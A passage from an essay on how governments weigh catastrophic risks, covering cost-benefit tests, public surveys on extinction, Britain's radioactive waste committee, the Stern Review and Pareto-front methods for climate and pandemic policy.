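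Suppose the poorer half of Americans would pay for safety at a rate of $3 million per life and the richer half at $11 million, an average of $7 million. The package costs $1,212 a head and, after discounting, is worth about $840 to each person in the poorer half and $3,080 to each person in the richer half. It passes the cost-benefit test, but if everyone pays the same tax, the poorer half would be better off without it by their own valuation. If the poorer half pays $500 each and the richer half $1,924, everybody gains. Shulman and Thornley's claim that such policies tend not to make citizens pay much more than their own interest justifies therefore depends on the tax system as well as on the test.

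Altruistic payments raise the problem again, because no standard value hides the differences in what people would pay. An average of $5 could mean that everyone would give $5, or that 1 per cent of people would give $500 and the rest nothing. In the second case, a wealthy minority's moral view would determine a national budget. An analyst could correct for income with distributional weights like those in the withdrawn White House guidance. But the analyst couldn't work out from people's payments how large the correction should be, so an official would have to choose it.

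### Lives abroad

The base case gives no weight to foreign lives, although a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people saves five million lives in expectation. If the government valued a foreign life at 1 per cent of an American one, the benefit would rise by about $170 billion.

Shulman and Thornley call protecting other countries an additional reason to fund the package, and they note that the Biden administration counted harm abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide. Leaving foreign lives out of the test can only lower the package's estimated benefit, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion that the package passes. The omission matters more when they turn the test into a general rule, because a precaution that saves few Americans but millions of people elsewhere could fail.

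They propose cooperation between countries to address some of these failures. A precaution that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States on the cautious figures, but a group of countries could share the cost. Smaller countries would need such a deal even for the original package. A country with a fifth of America's population and the same value per life would gain $129 billion from it, far less than it costs. Poorer countries would gain even less by this measure, because their citizens can pay less. A coalition that adds up national willingness to pay will therefore give more weight to the protection that rich countries want.

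Counting altruistic willingness to pay could also give weight to foreigners' welfare, but only to the extent that Americans care about it. Posner and Sunstein acknowledge that what Americans would pay to prevent atrocities abroad does not capture the full value of preventing them.

### Preference and permission

Citizens do not decide a policy when an agency measures what they would pay for it, even if the measurement is perfect. American agencies infer the value of a life mainly from wages. A roofer who takes an extra $1,000 a year for a riskier job has agreed to terms with his employer, but he has not agreed that the government may use his wage to decide how much to spend on preventing nuclear war, and he probably doesn't know that it might.

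Posner and Sunstein consider a version of this objection, that regulators should take their values from statutes instead of from willingness to pay. They concede that elections may reveal people's moral views more reliably than their spending does, since people may leave it to their representatives to set moral priorities. But statutes rarely specify how far regulators should go. Congress ordered companies to disclose their use of minerals that finance mass atrocities, and regulators estimated that their rule would cost about $5 billion. Congress didn't specify whether a slightly more effective rule would have been worth $50 billion. An agency has to set a limit, and it can at least explain one based on willingness to pay.

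This is the best argument for the method as a tool of government. *Virtue Analysis*, a reply to Sunstein, similarly grants that cost-benefit analysis can make an agency's actions more legitimate by preventing arbitrary results. But it objects that the method has trouble accommodating the values people bring to public debates about risk. A legislature could partly answer this objection by voting on the method itself: the value per life, the discount rate, the treatment of foreigners and the list of excluded preferences. Willingness to pay would then have authority because elected representatives had adopted it, and they could replace it.

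### The experts' share of the answer

The $7 million in the calculation comes from citizens' payments, but the 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. If the second figure is really half as large, the package fails to break even. If the total risk is a tenth of what they think, the package would have to remove a third of it to break even. Readers who share the public's values but distrust these forecasts can reasonably reject the policy.

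One reply is that, given the break-even point, experts need to judge only whether the cut exceeds 0.062 points, which is easier than estimating its exact size. An independent panel could make that judgement, so that people who favour the spending don't also supply the odds.

For pandemics, there is a better reply that does not rely on unprecedented events. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, or a 1 per cent chance each year. Cutting that chance by a fifth, to 0.8 per cent, is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, which is more than Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic part of the package to cost. The once-a-century frequency still rests on thin evidence, and the size of the reduction is still a judgement, but the argument does not depend on a forecast of five billion deaths. No comparable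 argument supports the nuclear war and AI parts of the package.

### Several catastrophes at once

The test also assumes that a government can assess each danger separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) proves that separate assessment can give the wrong answer when the dangers are large. In its simplest example, each of two future catastrophes is certain to halve consumption unless society prevents it. Preventing either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and later. With η at 2, society would give up as much as 40 per cent to prevent one of them, so each project passes the test on its own.

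If consumption is 1 today, and would be 1 later without any catastrophe, a simple score for how badly off people are is 1 ÷ consumption, added up over the two periods. Lower scores are better:

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | 5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one and suffer the other. Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so giving up another 35 per cent hurts more. They would pay 60 per cent, rather than 80, to prevent both catastrophes.

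Even starting with the best project and working down the list can lead to the wrong choice. Martin and Pindyck (2014), in a working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, describe three catastrophes. Preventing the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Preventing each of the others costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. A society that could prevent only one should choose the first, but if it can prevent any combination, it does best by preventing only the other two.

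This does little to weaken the case for the $400 billion package. The package would cost little more than a thousandth of US national output a year over ten years, and Martin and Pindyck confirm that the ordinary test works when projects are small and not too numerous. Looking at one danger alone can also make protection seem less valuable than it is. In the two-catastrophe example, society would pay only 33 per cent to prevent a catastrophe if it were the sole threat. It would pay more if the other threat remained, because people who may lose half their income to something else have more need of what is left. The result matters if governments extend the test to every large danger, including those that would cost several per cent of consumption to prevent.

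Martin and Pindyck tried this with rough figures for seven dangers. With η at 2, society should prevent a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With η at 4, it should also prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism or storms. A higher η favors preventing the climate catastrophe, which is unlikely but very severe, because it gives more weight to losses that leave people very poor. The "willingness to pay" here comes from a formula, not from anything citizens said or bought. Martin and Pindyck regard η and the rate of time preference as choices for policy makers, who might or might not care whether those choices reflect voters' values.

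## Asking citizens for the weights

A government could ask its citizens directly how it should weigh a catastrophe, instead of inferring their values from their wages. Surveys are the cheap way to do this, and researchers have used them to ask how bad extinction would be and how much risk people would tolerate. A British committee on radioactive waste tried a slower method, meeting repeatedly with citizens and interest groups to ask how much safety, cost and other criteria should count.

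### Surveys about extinction

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 people in Britain to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. They adapted the question from Parfit's comparison of peace and two nuclear wars, replacing the wars with unspecified catastrophes and lowering the smaller death toll from 99 to 80 per cent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Those who chose the second difference were counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

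Each participant read one of five versions of the outcomes, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans:

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
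| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% |

The reminder pointed out that humanity could recover and have a long future if some people survived, but none if everyone died. The last version described a world without war, crime or depression, and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people who get the plain question think mainly of the victims and neglect the long run. They included the zebra and sterility versions because they expected people to feel less strongly about the immediate harm in those cases. The results mostly fit this explanation, although the difference between the American figures for the sterility and plain versions could be due to chance.

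The percentages leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in a different order, which was 17 per cent of the British participants who got the plain question. That is reasonable in an experiment about Parfit's puzzle, but a government that did the same would be excluding citizens because their values were unusual. Some people do not think extinction would be bad, including 22 per cent of the 183 Americans in another of the researchers' samples.

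The researchers also recruited people who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of the 28 who got the plain question and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is tiny, but it is more direct evidence than Cremer and Kemp had that people devoted to this work hold values that most of the public, at least when unprompted, does not share.

Part of the disagreement may be about whether it is good to create happy people, as the total view holds and person-affecting views deny. Schubert and colleagues asked the 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, a little above the midpoint. *Population ethical intuitions* (2022), by Caviola and other colleagues, reports a clearer result: participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create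 unhappy ones. So people seem to give possible future lives some weight, but neither result shows how many such lives would balance one death today.

### From answers to weights

The answers to Parfit's question don't show this either. Suppose a participant counts every death equally and thinks that losing humanity's future is as bad as losing *F* lives. With eight billion people alive, the smaller catastrophe kills 6.4 billion. Extinction would add the other 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of *F*. She will find extinction uniquely bad if *F* is more than 4.8 billion, so we can learn from her answer only whether *F* is above or below that figure.

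Even if every citizen found extinction uniquely bad, the government would not know which of the two nuclear treaties discussed earlier they preferred. Treaty B, which makes the war that kills everyone slightly less likely, is better than treaty A only if *F* is more than about 71 billion. Someone who values the future at 20 billion lives finds extinction uniquely bad but should still choose A.

The effect of the wording is a separate problem, and it is more serious for some of the five versions than for others. More of the participants who read about the wonderful future found extinction uniquely bad, which was reasonable because they were judging the loss of a better future. A government could use the 77 per cent figure only if it had grounds for expecting such a future. The reminder is closer to a pure change of wording, and it raised the British figure from 23 to 50 per cent.

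Schubert and colleagues caution that the plain answers may not be people's considered views, and note that participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is some reason to prefer the answers people gave after the reminder, which was relevant and hard to dispute. But a reminder about the wars and cruelty that a long future might contain would have been just as relevant and might have moved people the other way, so whoever drafts the reminder has considerable power over the weight.

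The safest way to use such surveys is to ask the question in several fair versions and check whether the policy depends on which version's results the government uses. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package passes its cost-benefit test when only American deaths are counted, so it would pass whether 23 or 77 per cent of people found extinction uniquely bad. The choice between the treaties depends much more on the survey results, and a survey this crude should not decide it.

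### Priorities and tolerable risks

People's answers also change when they have to compare extinction with other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 63 per cent agreed. Another 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

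The 185 Americans also estimated how likely extinction was in the next hundred years, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to deserve the highest priority. The median answers were 5 and 30 per cent, compared with 15 and 40 per cent in a Chinese sample of 143. For 71 per cent of the Americans, the second figure was higher than the first, which implies that preventing extinction should not be the highest priority. But 63 per cent had agreed that it should be, so at least a third of the sample gave conflicting answers. The median participant also wanted 11 per cent of the world's income spent on reducing the risk. That is more than $10 trillion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $40 billion a year.

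Two experiments tested whether these priorities would shift. In one, half of the 1,000 participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, presumably because it made the larger stakes more vivid. But they divided limited resources between extinction and five other issues in about the same way as the other half. In the other experiment, a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on expected value changed neither the required chance nor the priorities.

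Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, direct comparisons are better evidence of public values than the thresholds, which fell by half when respondents were asked one extra question. But the comparisons still don't provide weights, because a ranking doesn't separate people's values from their beliefs about what the money would achieve. Someone may rank healthcare above preventing extinction because she cares more about today's patients, or because she thinks a hospital would achieve more with the money.

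Questions about acceptable risk can reveal more if they state both what people would gain and what they would give up. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94 per cent of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Four-fifths would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

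If the respondents reason by expected utility, the last two answers set lower limits on how bad they think the catastrophe would be. Someone who supports the delay accepts a sure loss to remove 4.5 percentage points of risk, so they must think the catastrophe at least 22 times as bad as the delay. Someone who refuses the 1 per cent risk must think the catastrophe at least 99 times as bad as the benefits are good. The aviation question gives no such limit, because respondents were not asked to give anything up for airline safety, which made it easy to ask for. Many of those who asked for it must have been among the half who did not rule out a 1 per cent risk, which is 300,000 times the risk of dying on a flight.

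Noetel wrote the article to argue for AI-specific regulation, and the survey suggests that Australians would accept a slower pace. But only 23 per cent of them trusted technology companies to keep AI safe. Some may have refused the bargain because they doubted that the companies would deliver the benefits or keep the risk to 1 per cent. Their answers would then reflect distrust as well as values, and a government that used them as weights would overestimate how much people care about avoiding the catastrophe relative to gaining the benefits.

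### Britain's radioactive waste committee

A survey respondent has a few minutes and nobody to ask what a question means. In 2003, the British government gave a new Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) more than two years and a few million pounds to find a policy that would protect people and "inspire public confidence". Earlier attempts had failed for three decades. Local protesters had stopped test drilling, trade unions and Greenpeace had helped to end dumping at sea, and in 1997 the government had rejected an underground laboratory near the Sellafield nuclear site. CoRWM estimated that Britain's existing nuclear activities would produce about 478,000 cubic metres of the more dangerous waste, enough to fill the Royal Albert Hall five times. Some of it could stay hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years.

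The choice of whether to bury the waste shares some features with decisions about global catastrophes, though a leak would not be one. Burial is hard to undo, and people in the distant future will live with the result. Supporters argued that engineers could be confident enough in a well-chosen site, and that a better method was unlikely to turn up. Opponents thought this confidence was overstated and wanted to keep the waste where later generations could reach it.

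CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee started from 15 options, including firing the waste into space and burying it in ice sheets. Members judged the options against ten pass-or-fail criteria, such as whether an option would place an unacceptable burden on future generations. Nine were in the draft shown to the public, and the tenth came from the consultation. It ruled out sending the waste abroad if Britain could deal with it at home. By the end of 2005, the shortlist was long-term interim storage, burial deep underground ("geological disposal"), a phased version of burial, and shallow disposal for waste from dismantled reactors.

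CoRWM divided these into 14 variants, partly in response to what people had told it. Many people wanted to minimise transport, so it added stores close to where the waste already was. Most wanted protection against terrorists, so it added fortified stores.

The committee then used multi-criteria decision analysis, which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores using explicit weights. Specialists scored the options. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, nearly 200 experts advised on how the options performed against 11 main criteria, including safety, security, cost and the burden on future generations. The criteria came from engagement with the public and interest groups.

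Four citizens' juries, eight round tables of people from communities with nuclear sites, and a national forum of interest groups also advised on the weights. According to Dietz and Morton, the juries and round tables met three times each, and the forum met four times. CoRWM reported back to all of them between meetings so that they could see what it had done with their views. It also received about 700 written and online responses and ran a project with 1,305 students at 15 schools in Bedfordshire.

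In July 2006 CoRWM recommended eventually burying the waste and storing it securely until a site was ready. It wanted the site built only in partnership with a willing community. Ministers accepted burial and interim storage that October, according to IEMA (2006), a professional body for environmental managers. Morton, Airoldi and Phillips (2009), who had all worked on the committee's analysis, described the recommendations as "remarkably well-received" in *Nuclear risk management on stage*.

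### How swing weighting works

CoRWM obtained the weights through swing weighting. In a typical version, a panel imagines an option that has the shortlist's worst score on every criterion. Its members choose the criterion they would most like to raise from the worst level to the best, and give that improvement, or swing, 100 points. They then give each of the other swings points in proportion to how much they value it. If safety gets 100, flexibility 60 and cost 40, the analyst divides each by the total of 200, which gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

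An invented example shows how such weights lead to a recommendation. Suppose experts have scored two options from 0 (the worst on the shortlist) to 100 (the best):

| | Long-term safety | Flexibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposal | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Storage | 40 | 90 | 60 |

A higher score for cost means a cheaper option. With the weights above, disposal gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 61, and storage gets 59. A panel that gives safety and flexibility 0.4 each will prefer storage by 64 to 54. If cost keeps its weight of 0.2 and safety has the weight *w*, flexibility has 0.8 − *w*, and disposal wins if

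50*w* − 70(0.8 − *w*) − 10 × 0.2 > 0

which means that *w* must be more than about 0.48.

Knowing this threshold is often more useful than knowing anyone's exact weights. If four juries put safety at 0.55, 0.6, 0.65 and 0.7, they all favor disposal despite their different values, so nobody has to settle which jury is right. If two juries choose 0.3 and two choose 0.7, the average of 0.5 narrowly favors disposal even though the juries are evenly split. CoRWM ran extensive checks of this kind, called sensitivity tests, in public. It varied both the experts' scores and the weights to see whether reasonable changes would alter its preferred options.

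The panel has to think about swings because the importance of a criterion depends on how much the options differ on it. If every option on the shortlist is nearly as safe as the others, cost should probably decide, even though almost everyone will agree that safety matters more. Suppose the committee in the example adds a reckless option, such as leaving the waste in the open, and the safety scale becomes five times as long to include it. Disposal now scores 98 on safety and storage 88, so the gap shrinks from 50 points to 10. A panel that still gives safety a weight of 0.5, because safety is as important as ever, will find that storage wins by 18 points, though neither option has changed. A panel that understands the method will give safety five times as many points as before, and disposal will win again.

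Weights obtained this way apply only to the shortlist the panel considered. A department planning for pandemics could reuse a value of a statistical life, but not the waste committee's safety weight. But the citizens who helped with the weights knew what decision the weights were for.

### Why the Stern Review did not ask

Three months after CoRWM reported, Stern published his review for the same government. It too dealt with uncertain and largely irreversible harm to distant generations, but the public had almost no part in it. Stern's team of civil servants, based in the Treasury, relied on cost-benefit analysis and a range of technical models. The team issued a call for evidence in October 2005, and in January 2006 Stern presented his early views in a lecture in Oxford and invited responses. The team also consulted academics, officials and campaigners in Britain and in countries including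 Brazil, China, India and the United States. These people had no formal way to find out whether their views made any difference.

Dietz, who worked full-time on Stern's team, and Morton, one of the consultants who ran CoRWM's multi-criteria analysis, compare the two reviews. They judge both to be "fit for purpose" but acknowledge that they may be somewhat biased themselves. Their explanation of the difference does not particularly favour either review, because it depends mainly on politics.

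They find no explanation in the science. Both reviews accepted the mainstream view of a fairly well-understood subject, and both had to extrapolate from the distant past to conditions nobody had observed. The problems differed more in scale. Britain had committed to dealing with its own waste, and some community had to live beside it, so local resistance could stop any plan. No single country can stop climate change, so a British policy would achieve little unless other governments joined in.

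The two reviews had different people to persuade. Britons distrusted the nuclear industry and the officials who handled it. On climate change, 63 per cent of Britons in a 2004 poll wanted major action immediately, even at major cost, compared with 48 per cent of Americans. The government needed an economic case that would convince sceptics abroad, and a House of Lords committee had criticised its climate policy for lacking economic evidence.

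The instructions to each review largely fixed its method. CoRWM had to listen to people and identify criteria, while Stern had to examine costs and benefits. The people in charge also used the tools they knew. Neither review seriously considered the other's approach. One paper that CoRWM commissioned dismissed economic methods in a single line, with the question of how anyone could put a value on a feeling of wellbeing.

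On this account, the government asked the public about values where the public could block the policy, and did not ask where the public already agreed. That is a sensible way to avoid protests, but a policy can be acceptable to the public without being legitimate. Stern's low discount rate was at least as contestable a value judgement as any of CoRWM's weights, and it affected far more people. British voters supported action on climate change, but that did not show that they accepted his view of what they owed to people born centuries later.

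### Analysis and deliberation

Dietz and Morton judge both reviews by a model from *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report that Paul Stern and Harvey Fineberg edited for the US National Academy of Sciences. (Paul Stern is not the Stern of the Stern Review.) The report defines analysis as the systematic use of an expert community's methods, such as those of statistics, engineering or law, to build understanding. Deliberation is any formal or informal process in which people raise issues and consider them together. They may exchange views, weigh evidence and try to persuade each other.

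The model's main claim is that analysis and deliberation improve each other, so an organisation that makes risk decisions should plan how to combine them. Deliberation can show analysts which harms to study. Their results then give people something definite to discuss, and the discussion may lead to further analysis. CoRWM went through several such rounds. People's worries about terrorism led to new variants, which experts scored, and outsiders could comment on the scores before the committee used them. Experts deliberate too, for instance when they review each other's papers. By this definition, Stern's team deliberated a good deal, but mostly with people who already had influence over climate policy.

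Dietz and Morton argue that Stern should have asked whether the public felt a strong obligation to future generations, and what kind of obligation it was. Critics complained that he had not shown clearly enough how much his conclusions depended on the discount rate. Evidence of the public's views might have helped him answer them. Citizens who had thought the matter through might also have been more willing to keep paying when the economy weakened.

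It would not have been hard to ask a jury, in plain language, how many people a policy would have to save a century from now to be as good as one that saves 100 people today. The answer is about 110 at Stern's rate of pure time preference and about 440 at Nordhaus's.

CoRWM had the opposite weakness. It described the uncertainties at length but mostly in words, and its analysis represented them through criteria such as "flexibility", without probabilities. It called for more research into the long-term safety of burial, but because it had not shown how large the uncertainty was, nobody could tell how much research was enough. The government did not commit new money. Before the committee finished, the Royal Society had urged it, in *The long-term management of radioactive waste*, to engage more effectively with scientists, and wanted any successor to have much stronger scientific capacity.

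The lack of probabilities also affects what the public's weights mean. Flexibility is valuable mainly because somebody may invent a better way of dealing with the waste, or find a fault in the old one. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, flexibility is worth about ten times as much as if it is 5 per cent. Citizens who aren't told the chance have to guess it, so the weight they give flexibility combines a value with a forecast they are badly placed to make. Dietz and Morton recommend formal methods such as decision trees, which set out what people might learn later and how they could respond. With a decision tree, experts could estimate the chance of a better method while citizens judged how much it would matter.

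Dietz and Morton accept that more mathematics can drive ordinary people out of the discussion. But they point out that CoRWM's juries had time to learn because they met repeatedly, and that Stern's model concentrated its main ethical assumptions in a few numbers that a lay person could understand. The second point is stronger, because citizens can say how much a child born in 2090 should count without following a climate simulation.

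### What the weights leave to others

Even when citizens help set the weights, other people still choose the criteria, and that choice can reverse the result. In the invented example, the panel gave safety 50 points, flexibility 30 and cost 20, and disposal won by 61 to 59. Suppose the organisers split flexibility into "ability to retrieve the waste" and "ability to use new technology", and each option scores the same on both as it did on flexibility. People often give a criterion more total weight when it is listed as two items. If the panel gives each half 20 points and leaves the other weights unchanged, flexibility has 40 points out of 110, and storage wins by about 62 to 57. CoRWM's criteria carried a similar risk, because an option that is unsafe in the long run could lose points both for safety and for its burden on future generations.

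Screening can matter even more than the list of criteria. Weighting allows a strong score on one criterion to make up for a weak score on another, but an option that fails a pass-or-fail test is eliminated whatever its other strengths. CoRWM eliminated permanent storage because of the burden on future generations and the risks to security and health. Anyone who wanted people to watch over the waste for ever could not bring that option back by giving flexibility a high weight. CoRWM did consult the public on the screening criteria and the shortlist, and few people asked it to restore an option it had dropped. But members decided what counted as an unacceptable burden, partly on the basis of 31 hurried studies that the committee's own evaluator called "fairly basic", though adequate for their purpose.

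Experts and engineers can also change which option ranks first by improving an option. Phased disposal keeps the underground vaults open for a time so that people can monitor the waste and move it if necessary. Suppose this raises disposal's flexibility score from 20 to 60 and leaves its other scores unchanged. Disposal then ranks first whenever safety's weight is above about 0.33, and many people who disagree about the weights would now agree on the policy. Nuclear Engineering International reported that most of CoRWM's options performed the same or very similarly on most criteria. If every option scores the same on a criterion, that criterion doesn't affect the ranking, whatever weight the public gives it.

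The most serious objection is that citizens did not have the last word. CoRWM took account of what the juries and interest groups told it, but its members made the final judgement on every weight. They also assessed the options as a whole, without the formula, and compared the two results. The government could then accept or reject the advice. The committee acknowledged this in its report: "While democratic deliberation informs, representative democracy ultimately decides."

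There are good reasons for that arrangement. Four juries are too small to speak for a country, they may disagree, and jurors, unlike ministers, do not answer to voters. A formula can also give an absurd result if somebody left out a criterion, and an overall assessment may catch the mistake. But if members can choose the weights themselves, public participation is only advice, and a committee that wanted a particular outcome could look for weights that produced it. In the invented example, lowering the weight of safety from 0.50 to 0.47 is enough to change the outcome.

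Sensitivity tests can show whether this discretion changed the result. If burial ranks first under every jury's weights, the committee's final say hardly matters. If burial ranks first under the committee's weights but not under the juries', the committee has replaced the public's values with its own and should have to defend that in writing, as Welsh public bodies must when they reject advice from the commissioner for future generations. The committee could also commit to a range of weights before it sees the scores, which would make it harder to pick weights to suit an option it already favoured.

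As a further safeguard in Britain's waste policy, CoRWM wanted communities to volunteer to host the waste. National weights could then favour burial without forcing any particular town to live above it. In January 2013, Cumbria's county council voted to withdraw from the search for a site, although the borough council for the area around Sellafield wanted to continue.

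## Showing the trade-offs instead of one optimum

To recommend a policy using willingness to pay or swing weighting, analysts need an exchange rate between values. They can also postpone the weighting. They score every policy separately on each objective, discard any policy that is worse than another on every objective, and show decision-makers what they would gain and lose by choosing one remaining policy over another.

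### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a government wants to reduce the chance of a catastrophic pandemic over the next decade, and also wants to spend as little as possible. It has four invented policies to choose from:

| Policy | Cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | $10 billion | 1.6% |
| Monitoring | $40 billion | 0.9% |
| Border checks | $50 billion | 1.2% |
| Vaccine factories | $90 billion | 0.7% |

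Border checks cost more than monitoring and leave a higher risk. Monitoring therefore dominates border checks, meaning it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Nothing dominates the other three policies. They form the Pareto front, the set of options for which no alternative is better on one objective without being worse on another.

Someone who cares only about cost and risk can ignore border checks, however they weigh the two. Their choice among the other three policies depends on the weight. Moving from stockpiles to monitoring costs an extra $30 billion and removes 0.7 percentage points of risk, or about $43 billion per point. Moving from monitoring to vaccine factories costs another $50 billion and removes 0.2 points, or $250 billion per point. Monitoring is the best policy for anyone who would pay between $43 billion and $250 billion per point.

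A front can also contain reasonable compromises that aren't the best option under any fixed weight. If a court bans monitoring, border checks join the front, at $100 billion per point compared with stockpiles. But moving from border checks to vaccine factories costs only $80 billion per point, so anyone willing to pay for the checks would prefer the factories. A minister who could raise only $60 billion might still sensibly choose border checks, but she wouldn't see that option if an analyst showed her only the winner under each weight.

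### How a computer finds a front

A climate policy can set a different emissions cut for every few years until 2300, so nobody could list all the possible policies. Garner, Reed and Keller (2016), in *Climate risk management requires explicit representation of societal trade-offs*, searched for the front with an evolutionary algorithm called Borg. Such a search works roughly like this:

1. The program generates a varied set of policies, largely at random.
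2. It runs each policy through a model and records the score on every objective.
3. It keeps an archive of the policies that no other policy dominates.
4. It makes new policies by combining parts of good ones, such as the early cuts from one and the later cuts from another, and by adding random changes.
5. It scores the new policies, archives any that nothing dominates, and deletes any that they dominate.
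6. It repeats the last two steps until further rounds bring little improvement.

Borg also tracks which ways of making new policies have worked and uses those more often. To stop the archive from filling with near-copies, it ignores very small differences in scores. For example, Garner and colleagues set the precision for the chance of meeting a temperature target at one percentage point. They stopped when more searching would have brought only marginal gains, which left them with 2,914 policies. Such a search can miss parts of the true front, so a policy in the archive is only the best of its kind found so far.

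### Four objectives for the climate

The model was a version of DICE, in which Nordhaus links the world economy to the climate. Economists normally use it to find the one policy that maximises expected utility from consumption. An analyst who is worried about passing 2°C of warming could give any higher temperature an enormous cost. But as Garner and colleagues point out, this hides the weighting inside the cost function, where it is hard to examine. They kept expected utility as one objective and added three more:

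| Objective | Worst value on the front | Best value on the front |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, expressed as lost consumption | 4.74% | 1.71% |
| Chance of staying within 2°C | 0% | 100% |
| Cost of cutting emissions | 3.42% | 0.03% |
| Climate damages | 5.32% | 0.45% |

The utility figures compare each policy with a world without climate damage. Costs and damages are discounted shares of consumption. Garner and colleagues ran every policy in 100 versions of the climate, which differed in how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The chance of staying within 2°C is the share of those versions in which warming never exceeds that limit.

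No policy achieves the best value on all four objectives. The policy that maximises expected utility increases emissions cuts slowly and most closely resembles the policy that minimises only the cost of cutting emissions. Garner and colleagues attribute this to the model's discount rate.

The slow start also makes it impossible to stabilise warming reliably at 2°C. In a second search, Garner and colleagues capped changes in the world's emissions cuts at 20 per cent in any five years, which they considered generous. The policies that did best on temperature and on damages then became impossible, and the archive shrank to 2,251 policies. A government that follows the utility-maximising policy for a few decades therefore rules out options for its successors, who may weigh the objectives differently.

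Garner and colleagues picked two compromise policies to illustrate what a negotiation might produce. One spends more on cutting emissions, which greatly reduces future damages and makes warming more likely to stay within 2°C, with a relatively small loss of expected utility. In the table, expected utility varies by about three per cent of consumption across the whole front, while the chance of staying within 2°C varies from zero to 100 per cent.

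None of this proves that maximising expected utility is a mistake. DICE already counts damages and the cost of cutting emissions, because both reduce consumption. Someone who accepts its discount rate and damage estimates has no reason to choose a different policy. With a discount rate as low as Stern's, the utility-maximising policy would cut emissions faster and look less like the cheapest policy. The front is most useful to people who doubt those assumptions, because it shows what they would give up by following the model's single recommendation.

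Garner and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. DICE combines all countries into one total, so it cannot show how a policy divides losses between rich and poor countries. Their four objectives cover a small part of what people care about, and no real decision-makers chose the compromises. They call their sample of the uncertainties "rather shallow", which matters a good deal for catastrophes. Their distribution gives only about a 1 per cent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than 5.6°C, a far thinner tail than Weitzman's. With 100 sampled versions of the climate, a one-in-a-thousand outcome would probably not appear.

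### When experts disagree about the model

Garner and colleagues varied the climate but used only one model of the economy. For many catastrophic risks, experts disagree about which model is right. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term deep uncertainty for cases where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

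Joseph Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced a method for such cases, many-objective robust decision making, in 2013, using a Texan city's water supply as their example. Analysts first search for a Pareto front under one set of assumptions. They then test each policy on the front in hundreds or thousands of other plausible futures, built from rival models and different values for the disputed quantities. The analysts need not agree on how probable any of these futures is. They count how often each policy meets the government's minimum requirements, look for the conditions under which it fails, and use what they learn to design better policies.

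The four pandemic policies can illustrate the test. Suppose experts are divided between three models, which give these figures for the remaining risk:

| Policy | Original model | Wastewater tests miss the pathogen | Vaccines take much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Monitoring | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Border checks | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Vaccine factories | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.5% |

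If the government wants the risk to be at most 1.4 per cent, only border checks meet that target in all three models. A search that used only the original model would have discarded border checks, so it is safer to search under several models from the start.

This test also depends on value judgements. If the government sets the limit at 1 per cent instead of 1.4, border checks fail in all three models, while monitoring and vaccine factories each succeed in two. Counting successes can also bring probabilities back in, because it treats the models as equally credible. If the analysts added ten variants of the model in which wastewater tests miss the pathogen, monitoring would meet the 1.4 per cent limit in only two models out of 13, without any new evidence about pandemics.

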